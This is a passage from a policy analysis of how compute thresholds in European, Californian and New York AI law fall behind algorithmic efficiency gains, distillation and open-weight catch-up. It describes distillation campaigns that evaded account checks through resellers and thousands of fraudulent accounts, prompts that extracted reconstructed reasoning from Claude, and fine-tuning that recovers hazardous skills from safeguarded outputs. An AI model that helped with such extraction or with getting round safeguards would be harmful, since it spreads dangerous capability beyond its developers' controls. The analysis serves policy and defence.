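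The numbers are high partly because Scher measured catch-up, meaning how little compute later developers need to repeat what someone has already done. Later developers can learn from the first developer's methods and train on its model's outputs. Most older studies tried to measure how much the leading developers gain from better methods. Catch-up matters more for a compute threshold, because the concern is that a model trained with little compute could have the same dangerous ability as an earlier model trained with much more.

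Models that use compute wastefully can also inflate the estimate. xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one level of the index, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute, although training had not become ten times as efficient in that week. A critic suggested that Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B accounted for the whole result. When Scher removed both, the average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The critic accepted this but still thought the estimate was too high, partly because developers increasingly tune their models to popular benchmarks.

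Scher and the critic nonetheless made similar forecasts of how much less compute a developer would need by September 2026 to match a DeepSeek model from a year earlier. Scher's central forecast was a 20-fold reduction, and the critic's was about 13-fold.

Ho's own best guess is that the compute needed falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. Tenfold is a reasonable central figure, but Ho warns that the evidence is poor. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and the statistical methods tend to assume that all developers are equally efficient at any given time.

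Some often-quoted rates measure something other than training compute. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) measures ability per parameter. In a trend fitted to 29 open models, this doubled about every 3.3 months, according to *Condensing Law of Security Information* (2026). That is about 12-fold a year, but a smaller model doesn't necessarily take less compute to train. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures what users pay for a given benchmark score.

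| Estimate | What falls | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pre-training compute at the largest budgets, 2012–2023 | 2.1 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, direct check | Training compute for a given capability score | 10 |
| Scher | Least training compute for a given index score, 2023–2025 | 16–60 |
| Ho | All training compute, best guess | 10 |
| *Densing Law of LLMs* | Parameters for a given performance | about 12 |
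| *The Price of Progress* | Price of using a model with a given score | 5–10 |

The rate may also differ between skills. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested the factual knowledge of 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026. Newer models scored no higher than older ones of the same size, although ability per parameter on reasoning tests doubles about every 3.5 months. If dangerous skills follow this pattern, small models will catch up faster at writing exploits, which relies heavily on reasoning, than at laboratory work that depends on obscure details. A search tool could supply some of those details, but not the ones that nobody has written down.

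### Do the gains depend on scale?

Gundlach and colleagues trained small LSTMs and Transformers, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and compared how much compute each type needed to predict text equally well. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grew with scale.

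Extending this trend to 2023 training budgets and adding other improvements gave a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold since 2012. The switch to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a tiny model trained with 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over a decade could be only 20-fold, less than the gain from better chips.

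Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better methods have helped large developers more than small ones. This should give regulators little reassurance, because the small scale in that comparison, 10^16 FLOP, is a billion times below the European threshold. A company that trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, half the threshold, is small only compared with the leading developers, and it can use most of the same improvements.

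The result also makes past rates a poor guide to the future. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models appears to get about 63% more efficient every year when measured against LSTMs, but stays twice as efficient throughout when measured against ordinary Transformers. The developer that first reaches a new dangerous ability in 2026 will almost certainly use a Transformer already, so its followers can't save compute by switching to one and will need better data, better training or a new design.

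*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms don't help a developer who lacks the compute to exploit them. A well-placed compute threshold would then last indefinitely, because no algorithm could reduce the compute needed for the capability below it. But the experiments behind the scale argument are far too small to establish that this case holds. Ho points out that their results are extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, and the experiments leave out the later training that has driven much recent progress.

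### How long a threshold covers a capability

If a capability first takes C FLOP and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year, it takes C / r^t FLOP after t years. Setting this equal to a threshold T and solving for t gives:

t = log(C/T) / log(r)

If a capability first takes 10^26 FLOP and the threshold is 10^25 FLOP, C/T is 10. The threshold then covers the capability for log(10)/log(3), or 2.1 years, if r is 3, and for one year if r is 10. The table also includes a capability that first takes 3 × 10^26 FLOP, compared with California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

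| Yearly fall (r) | From 10^26 to Europe's 10^25 | From 3 × 10^26 to California's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 3.1 years | 18 months |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 12 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 20 | 9 months | 4 months |
| 60 | 7 months | 3 months |

Each tenfold increase in starting compute adds the same number of years, because the formula depends on the logarithm of C/T. Developers that use more compute for their flagship models therefore give regulators more time, but not in proportion to the extra compute.

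The period is shorter if the first developer used more compute than it needed. If it used five times as much as the best methods at the time required, an efficient rival would need only C/5 from the start. With r at 10, the compute needed for a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would then fall below the European threshold in less than four months instead of a year.

However, t is only when the most efficient developer can get under the threshold. The 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found corresponds to more than a year and a half of progress when r is 10. At t, less efficient developers would still need enough compute for the law to cover them. That helps a regulator who wants to supervise most developers, but it helps much less if a single downloadable model is enough to spread the capability.

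### Training compute against measured capability

Epoch AI publishes estimates of training compute alongside its capability index, the ECI. It labels its confidence in each estimate, from "Confident" through "Likely" to "Speculative".

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 122–126, depending on version |
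| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Confident | 133.1 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 147.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | Confident | 140.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, took about 28% as much compute as GPT-4 and scored at least 22 points higher. For comparison, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 was about 8 points. The European threshold would cover GPT-4 if a company released it today, but not Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 or OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Kimi K2.5's estimated compute is more than half the threshold, so a modest error in the estimate could put it above.

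DeepSeek's two models are evidence against the idea that progress requires ever more compute. The newer model scored 13 points higher than the one from a year earlier, with only about a quarter more training compute. Some of the gain probably came from longer reasoning, since DeepSeek-V3.2 was scored in its "thinking" mode.

Grok 4 used about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 for a similar score, and came out only six months earlier. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 with 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, also a speculative estimate, so Grok 4 had probably used far more than it needed. The gap between Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 is not a credible measure of progress, since it would imply that the compute needed falls several thousandfold a year. It is still relevant to the law because it suggests that two models with similar general ability can be on opposite sides of both the European and the Californian thresholds.

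Gemma 2 27B, a Google model from June 2024, is a fairer test of the yearly rate. It used a tenth of GPT-4's compute and scored 122.5, about the same as the June 2023 version of GPT-4. Counting from GPT-4's first release in March 2023, the compute needed fell tenfold in 15 months, or about sixfold a year. This is only a rough check because both scores are uncertain by several points, but it fits Ho's range better than either extreme.

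### Where the newest open-weight flagships fall

The largest open-weight models may be moving back above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token. By the 6ND formula, the model would cross the threshold at about 16 trillion training tokens.

There is no clear public count of K3's training tokens, but it is probably above that. Moonshot's earlier model, *Kimi K2* (2025), had 32 billion active parameters and was pre-trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which took 3 × 10^24 FLOP. If Kimi K2.5 had the same number of active parameters, Epoch's compute estimate implies about 30 trillion tokens. Training K3 on that many tokens would take 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

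It is harder to tell whether DeepSeek's V4-Pro crosses the threshold. It has 49 billion active parameters, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, so it would need 34 trillion training tokens to cross. That is plausible given that MiniMax used 29 trillion, but V4-Pro could easily be just below the threshold. The UK AI Security Institute found V4-Pro comparable in cyber ability to Anthropic's Opus 4.5.

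K3 is also much more capable than the open-weight models in the table. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for it, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That score, which is not Epoch's own, would put K3 level with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated High for cyber, though equal general scores don't imply equal hacking ability. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 166, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

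Moonshot reports that K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2 because of changes to its architecture, training and data. The two models came out a year apart, so this gain is close to the older estimate of threefold a year and well below Ho's estimate of tenfold. This is a developer's own figure for one pair of models, but it suggests that a company can improve its methods more slowly than catch-up estimates imply and still gain a lot of capability by using more compute.

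A compute threshold can cover the most capable open-weight model when it first appears and still miss a later model that matches it with less compute. If K3 took 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP and the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, an equally capable model could be trained with less than the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in a little over three months. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, that would take about seven months.

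### Replacing training compute with inference compute

*Beyond Training* suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might need only 10^24 FLOP if the model reasons for longer or tries many times. These figures are illustrative rather than measured. Under Ord's rule of thumb, in which ten times the inference compute has the same effect as five times the training compute, making up for a hundredfold cut in training would take about 700 times the usual inference compute.

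That may be affordable for a single attack. If developers balance size and data in the usual way, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute has about a tenth of the parameters, so each token costs about a tenth as much. The cost per task would then rise about 70-fold. Scher cites a study in which a successful exploit cost about $24 in model use. At 70 times that, an exploit would cost around $1,700, which is too much for mass fraud but cheap for breaking into a bank.

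Ord cautions that the extra computation might not keep helping. Repeated attempts help most when the attacker can quickly tell which one succeeded. An attacker can run an exploit to see whether it works, but a novice can't easily pick the correct laboratory advice out of 700 different answers.

Scher compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute. But the newer model was more expensive to use, because it cost about as much per token and wrote many more tokens while reasoning.

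Extra inference reduces the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so a threshold covers that capability for less time. If the extra inference is equivalent to multiplying training compute by s, the threshold lasts log(C/(sT)) / log(r) years. A tenfold gain would therefore reduce to zero the time that the European threshold covers a capability first reached at 10^26 FLOP. But s counts only inference beyond what the first model used. Leading models already reason at length, so a follower trying to match them can no longer get the original tenfold gain from reasoning.

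### Lowering, raising or indexing the threshold

Lowering the European threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP would extend its coverage of any given capability by 2.1 years if r is 3, or by one year if r is 10. It would bring in Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss-120b, but also Meta's Llama 3.1-8B, a 2024 model that Epoch estimates took 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and that scores 115.5, well below GPT-4. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000, so the duties would reach many small companies and some university groups.

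Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP, as in California, would shorten coverage by the same amount and could exempt more capable models while still covering weaker ones. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-5 would be exempt, but GPT-4.5 (3.8 × 10^26 FLOP) and Grok 3 (3.5 × 10^26 FLOP) would still be covered, although both score more than 10 points lower than GPT-5.

An indexed threshold would change automatically each year. To keep covering a capability, it would have to fall as fast as the compute needed for that capability. Suppose the capability first requires C FLOP, the threshold starts at T, and the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year. If the threshold falls by a factor of g each year, it covers the capability for log(C/T) / log(r/g) years, or indefinitely if g is at least as large as r. For example, a capability might first require 10^26 FLOP when the threshold is 10^25. If the compute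 needed then falls tenfold each year and the threshold falls threefold, the capability stays covered for 1.9 years, compared with one year under a fixed threshold.

A threshold indexed to fall faster would soon cover almost everyone who trains models. If it started at 10^25 FLOP and fell tenfold a year, it would reach 10^22 after three years, which is below the level where Europe's lightest duties now begin. Training a model that size would cost about $7,000 at 2024 prices. The rate would also be hard to choose, because the two ends of Ho's range would put the threshold after two years at 2.5 × 10^24 or 4 × 10^21 FLOP.

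Ord suggests two thresholds, one at 10^26 FLOP for all models and a lower one, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from large amounts of inference. This avoids having to count the compute users use for inference after release. But models trained to reason are now so common that the lower threshold would apply to most serious models, with much the same drawbacks as lowering the main one.

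A regulator could instead adjust the threshold based on test results. Each year it could give cheap models the same dangerous-capability tests, find the least training compute used by any model that showed a dangerous capability, and set the threshold just below that. The threshold would then track dangerous capabilities rather than general benchmark scores. But each adjustment would come after at least one dangerous model had appeared below the old threshold, and if that model was open-weight, the new threshold would not stop people from using copies they had already downloaded.

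## What distillation passes on to smaller models

Later developers can match an older model with less compute partly because they can train on its outputs. This is called distillation. The stronger model is the teacher, and the model that learns from it is the student. What the student gains depends on how good it already is and how much of the teacher's reasoning its developer can collect.

### Probabilities, answers and reasoning

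A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and then picking one. Ordinary training shows the model only the token that comes next in a real text. In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's whole list of probabilities. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, give the quantity that this training reduces at each token. In its simplest form it is:

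loss = −Σ p(a) × log q(a)

p(a) is the teacher's probability for token a, q(a) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. Suppose a text begins "The patient had a high" and the teacher gives 60% to "fever", 30% to "temperature" and 10% to "pulse". If the real text continues with "fever", ordinary training teaches the student only that "fever" was right. Distillation also teaches it that "temperature" was half as likely and "pulse" was possible, so the student gets more information from the same sentence.

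A company can read these probabilities from its own models, and anyone can compute them for an open-weight model. Companies that sell access to closed models normally give customers only text, or at most the probabilities of the few most likely tokens.

A developer needs only an ordinary account to train a student model on a teacher model's written answers. The developer sends the teacher many questions, discards the poor answers and fine-tunes the student on the rest. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a small 2024 project of this kind. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with GPT-4o mini. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on 10,750 examples in two languages.

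A developer can also train the student on the reasoning that the teacher writes out before its final answer. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss models show this reasoning to anyone, but closed models such as OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 hide it from users, as *Learning to Reason* (2025) explains. Hiding the reasoning gives only partial protection. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes prompts in which DeepSeek gave Claude a finished answer and asked for the step-by-step reasoning behind it. Claude's response is a plausible reconstruction rather than the original reasoning, but a student can still learn from it. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which helps a developer train a student by trial and error.

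### What DeepSeek's small models kept

The best-known distilled models come from DeepSeek, which released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek fine-tuned smaller models, including four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, on about 800,000 samples from R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares the distilled models' scores with R1's on competition mathematics (AIME), easier mathematics problems (MATH) and difficult science questions (GPQA).

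| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Reducing the student model from 32 billion parameters to 7 billion lowers its score by less than two points on MATH, but by 17 on AIME and 13 on GPQA. The smallest student still solves most of the easier mathematics problems, but on GPQA it scores only nine points above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A regulator who tested it only on easy problems would badly overestimate its ability.

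DeepSeek found that these students did better than small models it trained directly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries problems and gets rewarded for correct answers.

The distillation took very little compute. Epoch AI puts the 800,000 samples at about 4 billion tokens, so one training pass over them takes about 8 × 10^20 FLOP for a 32-billion-parameter student (6 × 32 billion × 4 billion). Alibaba had already used roughly 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train the underlying Qwen2.5 model on about 18 trillion tokens, so one pass of distillation added around 0.02%. The student did need a capable base model, and the examples may have drawn out mathematical ability that Qwen2.5 already had. On one view, a model gets nearly all its knowledge from that earlier training, and later examples mainly teach it how to present an answer. Better presentation can't explain the R1 students' AIME scores,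 though, because each problem has a single numerical answer.

Style matters when people judge a model by reading its answers. Epoch AI notes that voters comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, even though OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tests that need a lot of factual knowledge.

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that groups trying to reproduce DeepSeek's distilled models mostly used mathematics and coding problems, with reasoning from R1 that they had checked. Computers can automatically check answers to such problems and to many hacking tasks, but nobody can cheaply check hundreds of thousands of answers about laboratory work. Distillation may therefore spread cyber skills more easily than biological ones.

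### How much compute distillation saves

Busbridge and his co-authors, most of them at Apple, ran the largest controlled study of when distillation is worthwhile. They trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. A teacher's size and training data affected the student only by changing how well the teacher predicted text. Past some point, improving the teacher made the student worse, because the student could no longer imitate it well.

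With enough data or compute, ordinary training did at least as well as distillation. Distillation was more efficient only if the student's training budget stayed below a limit that rose with the student's size, and only if the teacher already existed or would have other uses. A company has such a teacher if it sells a flagship model or copies a competitor's. A start-up that had to train a teacher for a single student would do better to train the student directly. The models tested were far smaller than today's flagships, and the students learned by matching the teacher's probabilities. The results measure text prediction, not skill at a task.

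The evidence is patchier for commercial models. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation cuts the compute needed for broad ability several-fold, but not tenfold. One of its examples is Olmo 3, which beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so sixfold is an upper limit on what distillation saved. The catch-up rates that Scher measured already include whatever later developers gained by copying, so the saving from distillation doesn't add to them.

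Savings can be much larger on a narrow skill. For the R1 students, savings were several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student kept the same broad abilities as a teacher a hundred times its size, but an attacker may need only one of those abilities. According to another Reuters report, carried by MyJoyOnline, researchers linked to the Chinese military use the outputs of American models to train small specialised models that they can run locally.

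### Dangerous skills and refusals

There is little direct evidence on whether dangerous skills pass to student models. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's outputs closed about 40% of the gap between it and an unrestricted frontier model in one hazardous field. They scored written answers, so the figure doesn't measure success in a laboratory, and it may not hold for newer models because the ones they tested were released in 2024. Still, the result shows that refusals and filters on a closed model don't keep all of its dangerous skill from spreading.

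In cybersecurity the evidence is more circumstantial. The White House claimed in a memo of 23 April 2026 that models distilled without permission don't match the full performance of the original. Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but no longer always was. His example is the cyber ability of GLM 5.1, the predecessor of Zhipu's GLM-5.2. But we can't tell from a strong score how much of the skill came from a teacher model and how much from Zhipu's own training.

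Distillation passes on safety training less reliably than skill. Anthropic warns that models distilled from Claude without permission probably won't keep its safeguards. They certainly won't have its classifiers and account checks, because those run on Anthropic's computers. Whether they keep Claude's refusals is less certain, because they could in principle learn those from its answers.

In practice, distillation often fails to pass on the teacher's safety behavior. *DART* (2026) describes a student that learned its teacher's reasoning about when a question justifies treating demographic groups differently, but not the restraint that kept the teacher's answers safe. Distillation can even undo safety training that the student already had. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that students distilled on harmless tasks became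 better at those tasks but also more willing to help with harmful ones. The students were all fine-tuned by a method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters, so the size of the effect could differ with full training.

Developers can deliberately teach safety through distillation. *SafeSteer* (2026) used a teacher pushed to refuse almost everything, including harmless requests, and the student became safer without refusing harmless requests itself. But Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, found that students taught by stronger models to reason about safety could still retain unsafe behaviour from their base models.

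Reading the training data also isn't enough for developers to judge what a student will learn. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which a teacher's hidden traits passed to a student through data on unrelated subjects.

Weaker refusals in a student model matter more when a company sells access to the model and relies on refusals as one of its safeguards than when the weights are open. A determined user could train the refusals out of an open-weight model anyway.

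### Extraction through fake accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used services that resell access.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
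| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

Anthropic linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, payment methods and details that matched senior staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

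Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have collected 100 billion tokens, assuming 10 million exchanges of 10,000 tokens each. That is 25 times as much text as DeepSeek used to train the smaller models it distilled from R1, but only 0.3% of the 29.2 trillion tokens used to train MiniMax's M2 series. At 10,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would total 1.5 billion tokens.

OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns that month. The campaign Google reported involved 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote in the April memo that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

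On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026.

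Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list the American models they say DeepSeek distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in September. DeepSeek had released the original versions of both its models by January 2025, so at best the agencies were also counting later versions and got the period wrong. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that anyone can use without a fake account. These errors are a reason not to rely on the advisory for what was used to train a particular model, but they don't refute the main accusation, which Anthropic's account records partly support.

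Chinese officials had already responded to similar complaints in July, at a meeting with US Commerce Department officials in Chengdu. According to AsiaOne, they defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments.

### How much of the catch-up it explains

The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

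Epoch AI's estimate is consistent with both views. It compares leading developers with rivals that have about a tenth of their compute. If distillation reduces the compute a rival needs by a factor of three to five, it closes half to 70% of that tenfold gap on a logarithmic scale. Distillation could therefore be the largest single factor and still leave a gap that a company has to close in other ways. Epoch AI stresses that its evidence is limited and that student models usually still need large-scale reinforcement learning of their own to reason well across many kinds of task.

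Kimi K3 shows why the two are hard to separate. DW reported in July that it rivalled Claude Fable 5 on key benchmarks. That result fits the agencies' claim about its training data, but Moonshot probably also paid for a very large training run of more than 10^25 FLOP.

Anthropic has an interest in how Chinese companies' progress is explained, because it supports limits on chip exports to China. If those companies had caught up through better methods alone, chip controls would look ineffective. Anthropic argues that they caught up partly by extracting capabilities from American models, which requires advanced chips to do at scale. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese open-weight models.

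### The gap in the law

European guidelines don't count the computation used to train the teacher. They also leave out the computation used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell such data from other public text. A company that trains a model on a published collection of R1's reasoning therefore doesn't count the computation used to produce that collection. The guidelines aren't binding, but the European Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

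The guidelines do count the computation used to generate private synthetic data, but this usually adds little to the total. Generating 100 billion tokens with a teacher that has 500 billion active parameters takes about 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the European threshold. If the developer kept only one token in ten, ending up with 100 billion would take 10% of the threshold.

A developer that starts from someone else's open-weight model is even less likely to face a provider's obligations. Distilling R1 into the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model took around 0.02% of the compute originally used to train Qwen, far below the one-third at which a developer who modifies a model counts as a provider.

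The $5 million clause on distilled models in New York's original RAISE Act came closer to closing this gap. It applied only if the smaller model had capabilities similar to the larger one's, according to JD Supra. The March 2026 amendments removed the clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The law now relies on a compute total that includes fine-tuning, but training on a larger model's answers adds very little to that total.

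The original clause would have missed many student models anyway. At the 2024 prices Heim and Koessler used, training a student with 7 × 10^24 FLOP would cost about $4.9 million, just under the clause's cost limit, however large its teacher was.

Lawmakers could instead add the teacher's training compute to the student's total. But then a university group's weak model could count as exceeding 10^26 FLOP after being fine-tuned on a few thousand answers from a flagship model. New York's requirement that the student and teacher have similar capabilities would have avoided this, but only if somebody tested both models.

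Distillation isn't illegal in itself. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use forbid customers in most cases from using model outputs to build competing models, but these terms are hard to enforce against a foreign company that hides its identity by buying access through resellers.

### Countermeasures and their cost to ordinary users

AI companies look for patterns that ordinary customers rarely produce, such as thousands of similar prompts from linked accounts. The US agencies recommend that companies also watch for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and share what they find with other AI companies and cloud providers.

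Limits on individual accounts won't do much to prevent distillation. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. Spread over 20,000 accounts, the 800,000 samples used to train the smaller models distilled from R1 would come to 40 questions each, fewer than many people ask in a week.

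Companies can check identities more strictly. Anthropic has done so for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters most often exploited those routes. The extra checks therefore affect students, small firms and some of the researchers who try to find software flaws before attackers do.

The agencies also suggest subtly changing what suspected distillers receive, so that the answers are less useful for training. Honest customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing to check them. Suppose that 1,000 of a company's million accounts belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 0.5% of honest customers. It would flag 900 distillers and almost 5,000 honest customers. Hiding the model's reasoning affects all users, since it makes errors in the answers harder to spot.

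A company could stop outsiders from distilling its best model by keeping it private or selling it only to selected customers. That would protect closed models' lead over open-weight ones. The lead has averaged about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Once an open-weight model catches up, a developer can use it as the teacher without an account, and can train on the probabilities it assigns to every possible next token as well as on its text.

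## How far open-weight models trail the frontier

Epoch AI's four-month average lag covers general ability on public benchmarks. Access controls matter most for dangerous skills, and recent estimates of the lag in hacking mostly range from four to seven months. The estimates differ partly because the lag varies between skills and partly because researchers measure it differently.

### Measuring the lag

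*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first matched its score to when its weights were published. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level. By the same method, Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind at release, Kimi K3 was 95, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, and Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175.

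Measuring the lag on release day makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they usually are. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out. If developers release a new leading open-weight model every three months, and each is two months behind at release, the lag grows from two months to five before the next release and averages three and a half. Epoch AI averages the lag over every day in this way.

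The treatment of near-ties affects the estimate even more. Epoch AI counts an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model is significantly better. It recalculates its capability index on many random samples of the benchmark scores, and the open-weight model must score higher in at least 5% of them. This rule gives an average lag of four months for the period from January to late May 2026. Requiring a strictly higher score would raise it to six. Four months is a lenient figure given that the average gap in ability was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

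These studies also underestimate the lag because they measure it from a closed model's public release. OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra for some time before releasing it, and some closed models are never released.

### How the choice of test changes the answer

K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). A Korean news report gives the scores as 55 and 53 and ranks K3.1 Pro fourth overall, so some closed models were still ahead of it (송, 2026, *키미 K3.1 프로*). Raschka used another index from the same company, designed for comparisons over time, on which K3.1 Pro only matched Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI puts the chance that Astra is more capable than Fable 5.1 at 99% (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

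Saturated tests, on which every good model scores above 90%, make models look closer together than they are. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) therefore warns against using a single set of benchmarks for models from different years, since each benchmark suits models from a particular era.

Developers can also tune a model to well-known tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that Saxe called an emergency, on both public and private benchmarks. These are some of the scores in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026):

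| Test | Questions public? | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult science questions (GPQA) | Yes | 91.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |
| Fixing reported software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 75.3% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 41.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |

GLM-5.2 trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public software test and by 36 on PortBench, the private one. Tuning to the public test may explain only part of that difference, because PortBench is harder and would widen the gap anyway. But Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, and CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

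### Estimates of the general lag

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap in capability was 7 points. The lag varied a lot and sometimes vanished. In 2024, for example, Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

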